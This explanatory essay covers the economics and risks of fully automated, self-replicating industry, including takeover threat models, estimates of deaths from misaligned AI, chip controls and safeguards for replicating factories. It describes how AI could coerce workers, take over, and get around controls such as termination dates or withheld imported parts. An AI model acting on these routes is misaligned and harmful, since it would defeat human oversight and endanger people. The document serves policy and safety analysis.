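Freitas and Merkle quote a 1972 lecture in which Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" that would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities, generate electricity or raise chickens. He thought it could quickly end the economic difficulties of both rich and poor countries, or quickly lead to ecological disaster.

Binder thinks that within about a decade of full automation, everyone could live as well as a wealthy American does now. This roughly fits his growth figures, since output would have to double three or four times, and the first three doublings take 7.7 years in his model. But consumption stays at its present level in that model, so people would get most of the benefit afterwards, and only if the owners of the machines shared it or governments made them do so.

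Clean energy is a fairly direct benefit, because equipment accounts for most of the cost of wind and solar power. In *Toward deep automation*, Drexler argues that cheaper machinery would make renewable power and pollution-control equipment much cheaper. He also suggests growing more food in enclosures, which use less water and land but are expensive to build. However, more machinery means more mining, so production could do more damage in total even if it became cleaner per tonne.

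Robots could also take over dangerous work. Remote manipulators already keep people away from radioactive material. If AI makes robots cheaper to control, they could do the same in mines and on building sites, where sending a person now costs less. The workers they replace would be safer but would lose their wages.

A poor country might gain more from a seed factory than from a shipment of goods. Freitas and Merkle compare this to the Heifer Project, a charity that gives poor families livestock that can breed. A factory that needed imported chips would be less dependable than livestock.

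### Would AI still have a reason to keep people alive?

An AI that killed everyone while it still needed people to run the power stations would soon run out of electricity. This dependence would no longer protect people once AI was self-sufficient, meaning able to grow without human labour. Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone partly for this reason.

AI systems' dependence on human physical labor would protect only against the killing of everyone. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while people still did essential physical jobs. The systems might also manipulate or force people into building what the systems needed to become self-sufficient. An AI that attempted a takeover and failed could kill a great many people even if it could never have survived without human help.

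The number of workers an AI needs therefore matters. In her debate with Lee, Cotra said that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain a takeover. She and Lee disagree about how soon that might be. If Lee is right that it would take tens of millions of workers, spread over every mine and telephone line in the world, an AI would have to control a workforce the size of a country's. Those workers could strike or sabotage the equipment, and Lee hoped that people would not accept this arrangement.

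Another Planned Obsolescence post describes a much later point, when human help would only slow down AI production. Cotra expects every country to rely on a fully automated military by then, and thinks AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. The danger of a takeover could therefore begin well before AI systems become self-sufficient and keep growing long afterward.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about half of all people would die if misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, seized nearly all power. His guess for the chance of human extinction in that case is 25%. He attributes about 15 of those 25 percentage points to industrial growth, and the rest to the violence of the takeover or to AI whose goals included killing people.

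In the industrial case, machines would heat the oceans, or take apart forests and farmland for energy and materials, and people would die as a by-product, even if nobody wished them harm. If energy use kept doubling, this could happen surprisingly soon. Forethought's upper limit for solar power on Earth, about 3,000 times present energy use, is fewer than 12 doublings away.

Greenblatt expects many people to survive mainly because keeping them alive would take an AI little time and few resources. He thinks it would probably delay industrial growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources that AI could eventually reach in space. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept that. He puts the chance of at least slight concern at 85%, and the chance that slight concern would not be enough at 20%. That gives 0.85 × 0.8, or about a 70% chance that the AI would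 save most people from this cause of death.

One of the exceptions is a race between AI systems that can't agree to slow down. If their factories doubled every year, an AI that waited a month would have about 6% less factory capacity than its rivals at any given date. If factories doubled every week, its rivals would have about 20 times as much capacity as it did. A month's delay is trivial over billions of years but could be ruinous in a race, so the speed of doubling affects people's safety even if every AI has a little concern for them.

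A commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin instead disputes that people would die merely as a by-product of industry. He thinks this is unlikely because they would fight back, and he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. All these numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his own notes low-effort. Still, needing human labour is only one possible reason for AI to spare people, so losing that need would be most dangerous if AI had no other reason to spare them.

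### Would a lead last?

Binder writes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A lead of L years with a doubling time of T years multiplies output by 2^(L/T), so the advantage depends heavily on when the lead occurs. In Binder's model the first doubling takes 4.3 years, and at that average pace a two-year lead would give only about 1.4 times the output. A rival would therefore have some time to respond early on, before the gap became very large.

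With a constant doubling time, the ratio between two countries also stays the same if both are growing. The leader would keep pulling away only if larger economies grew faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores this possibility with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. Suppose k is 0.1, and the countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

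| Years | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

The formula predicts that the larger country's output will become infinite after five years, so it must fail before then. But a fairly short period of accelerating growth could turn a modest lead into a huge one.

Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other countries traded with one another, they would form a larger economy and grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies already have that much. Forethought thinks the US might pass half on its own, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If US output rose eightfold relative to everyone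 else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the US about 70% of the total.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. The US, for instance, would have to work out for itself how to build ASML's machines. Forethought replies that if a break in trade temporarily cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have the largest share. A government might accept a short setback for lasting dominance, or decouple gradually so that its output never fell. But the one-third example assumes equal losses, and a country that lost the ability to make new chips might suffer far more than one that lost a supplier of car parts.

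Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. A follower can copy what the leader had to discover, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built on American training methods for its R1 model. It can also buy a robot and take it apart. Even if American companies had the best AI, most of the world's factories and manual workers would still be abroad. For example, if American AI directed German workers in German factories to build robots, those robots and the next generation would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, which would mean blocking sales that its own companies wanted to make.

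A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects less copying, because once AI systems did all the research, no human employee would know the secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. He thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, unless others attacked it or imposed an extremely strict embargo. An embargo might work well against a small country, which would have to import many of its machines.

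Forethought deliberately excludes military intervention, which may be the most important response. A country that expected to be permanently outmatched would have a reason to sabotage or attack its rival while it still could, and large factories, ports and power lines are hard to hide. Nuclear weapons would still deter a richer rival, at least until it found a defence against them. The danger could therefore be greatest while one country is pulling ahead but does not yet have a decisive lead.

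Leaders might have very little time to handle such a crisis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the last century's events happening ten times as fast, in which case the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Drexler hopes that countries could use the new manufacturing capacity to deploy weapons that rivals could verify are purely defensive. But countries would have to agree on what counts as defensive, and a factory that can make interceptors quickly can probably make offensive missiles quickly too.

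### Would governments still need their citizens?

Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and fight wars, and Binder thinks this has helped keep governments accountable. Rulers who get their money from oil can ignore their people, and often do. Any state with automated factories and weapons would need neither workers nor soldiers, so its rulers could also ignore their people.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues more broadly that AI that replaces labour weakens society's incentive to care about people and makes those who already hold power more effective and harder to displace. Forethought adds that a small group that staged a coup could use obedient AI to run the government and the economy. One of the usual obstacles to a coup is that human soldiers and officials can refuse orders.

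People could lose influence without anyone seizing power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argued that even if AI did exactly what particular people wanted, civilisation could drift towards outcomes nobody wanted, such as growth for its own sake. The process would begin with people becoming unemployable. He noted that many listeners reject this step because there is no fixed number of jobs, and new ones have always replaced old ones. Binder expects people to keep some jobs, such as babysitting and singing. But a state that got nearly all its revenue from automated industry would have little financial reason to listen to the people doing those jobs.

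Norway is a counterexample to the comparison with oil states, because it was a stable democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from workers. But Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs its citizens' labour and taxes, and every existing state needs at least one of the two.

Binder thinks that in the early years of the boom, more people might move into factory jobs because there would not yet be enough robots. Their bargaining power would rise for a few years before it fell. Voters and workers could use that time to secure part ownership of automated industry, or legal limits on automated armies and police. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up, because those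 who came out ahead would have much less reason to sign.

### Could anyone still control AI through chips?

Since leading AI chips depend on TSMC and ASML, a few governments can restrict who gets them. The US already limits exports of AI chips. Forethought thinks extending these controls is probably the most likely way for one group of countries to outgrow the others.

If robots could build fabs anywhere, chip controls would become much less effective. This would probably happen late, because a country would have to copy the lithography machines and their suppliers as well as the fabs. Until then, governments could restrict machine tools and lithography equipment instead of finished chips. Chip controls might also slow down a rival's robots, since the robots would need data centres to direct them.

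A fab is also hard to conceal because it is huge and uses a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could find one more easily than they could find a stolen copy of an AI model. But finding a fab doesn't shut it down. Binder points out that even if the US and China agreed to give up automated industry, they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI.

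Governments can also restrict the AI itself. Binder reports that the US temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release in 2026. Such controls don't depend on chips being scarce, but they fail if someone steals the model's files or develops an equivalent model.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no one can monopolise advanced AI. But having more countries able to make AI chips makes it harder for governments to enforce a limit on dangerous AI, as well as for any one government to dominate.

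### Grey goo and the first safeguards

"Grey goo" is a popular name for tiny self-replicating machines that escape and turn the natural environment into copies of themselves. Engineers have proposed several ways to prevent this, most of which deprive the machines of something they need.

In von Neumann's design, every machine carries a description of itself. Merkle's broadcast architecture replaces that description with instructions that a central computer sends out one at a time. Each machine carries them out without storing them or doing any computing of its own, so replication stops if the signal stops. Freitas and Merkle compare this arrangement to a cell, in which messenger molecules bring instructions to millions of ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. They also say the architecture has the advantages of allowing smaller, simpler machines and letting an operator quickly switch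 them to making something new.

Another safeguard is to make the machines depend on imported parts. A factory with 96% closure could still add 25 tonnes for every tonne of imported parts it has stored, so this safeguard would require limits on stockpiles as well as deliveries.

A system can use both methods. In one design that Freitas and Merkle describe, tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, so their number keeps doubling. The arms need ready-made parts, outside power and signals from a computer, and they run out of room once they cover both surfaces.

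The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, turned ideas like these into voluntary guidelines in 1999 and 2000. Freitas and Merkle both helped to draft them. The main rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Among other things, the guidelines also recommend:

- keeping audit trails of what replicating systems make
- programming termination dates into devices
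- giving discounts on insurance to companies that comply
- restricting access to the manufacturing technology, but not to safe products made with it

They also recommend encrypting a machine's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it. Von Neumann's machines could pass some copying errors on to their descendants, but no machine could follow a scrambled blueprint, so harmful mutations couldn't spread. Someone with the key could still change the design on purpose.

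Dyson thought the guidelines might be slightly too cautious but could be relaxed with experience, as biologists had relaxed their rules for genetic engineering. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of whether self-replicating machines needed safety standards. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

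By then, some nanotechnologists had concluded that nobody needed free-living replicators. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summarises a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix, which argued that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with machines that don't replicate themselves. Drexler complained that fear of grey goo had drawn attention away from more serious issues, including strategic competition. If he and Phoenix are right, an accident is much less likely, because manufacturers have no commercial reason to build a machine that can survive in the wild. Someone could still build one as a weapon.

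### Which safeguards would suit ordinary factories?

An ordinary factory can't multiply unnoticed, because it needs ore, roads and a great deal of power. Its owner can also usually disconnect it. If its growth does get out of control, the more likely cause is that its owner, or the AI that runs it, is deliberately expanding it.

| Safeguard | How it might work in a factory | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
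| Outside instructions | A distant data centre controls the machines, as in the Autofac proposal | Whoever controls the data centre controls every factory |
| Imported parts | A separate company supplies the chips | Stockpiles, or factories that learn to make chips |
| Encrypted blueprints | Only approved machines can read the designs | Insiders with the key |
| Audit trails | Each machine has a number and a record of what it made | False records |
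| Termination dates | Machines stop unless people renew their licences | AI that can rewrite the software |

Most designs would import chips, so an outside supplier could limit replication by withholding them. This safeguard seems the most practical for those designs, but it is incompatible with full closure, in which the system makes all its own parts. A factory economy that supplies AI with more chips would make these "vitamins" itself. The supplier would have to withhold something else, and a capable AI would have a strong incentive to find a substitute.

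A more basic problem with the broadcast architecture is that its designers assumed people would control the central computer. If that computer runs an AI that people can't trust, the AI can direct all the machines at once. Requiring separate human approval for each new site would reduce this risk, but it would also slow growth, and a country in a race might drop the requirement.

Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", which Freitas and Merkle quote, describes automated factories that keep consuming resources after a war because the survivors can't tell them it is over. Each factory has a fixed territory, but nothing limits the network as a whole. Regulators could leave the same gap if they licensed each plant on its own merits without limiting the total.
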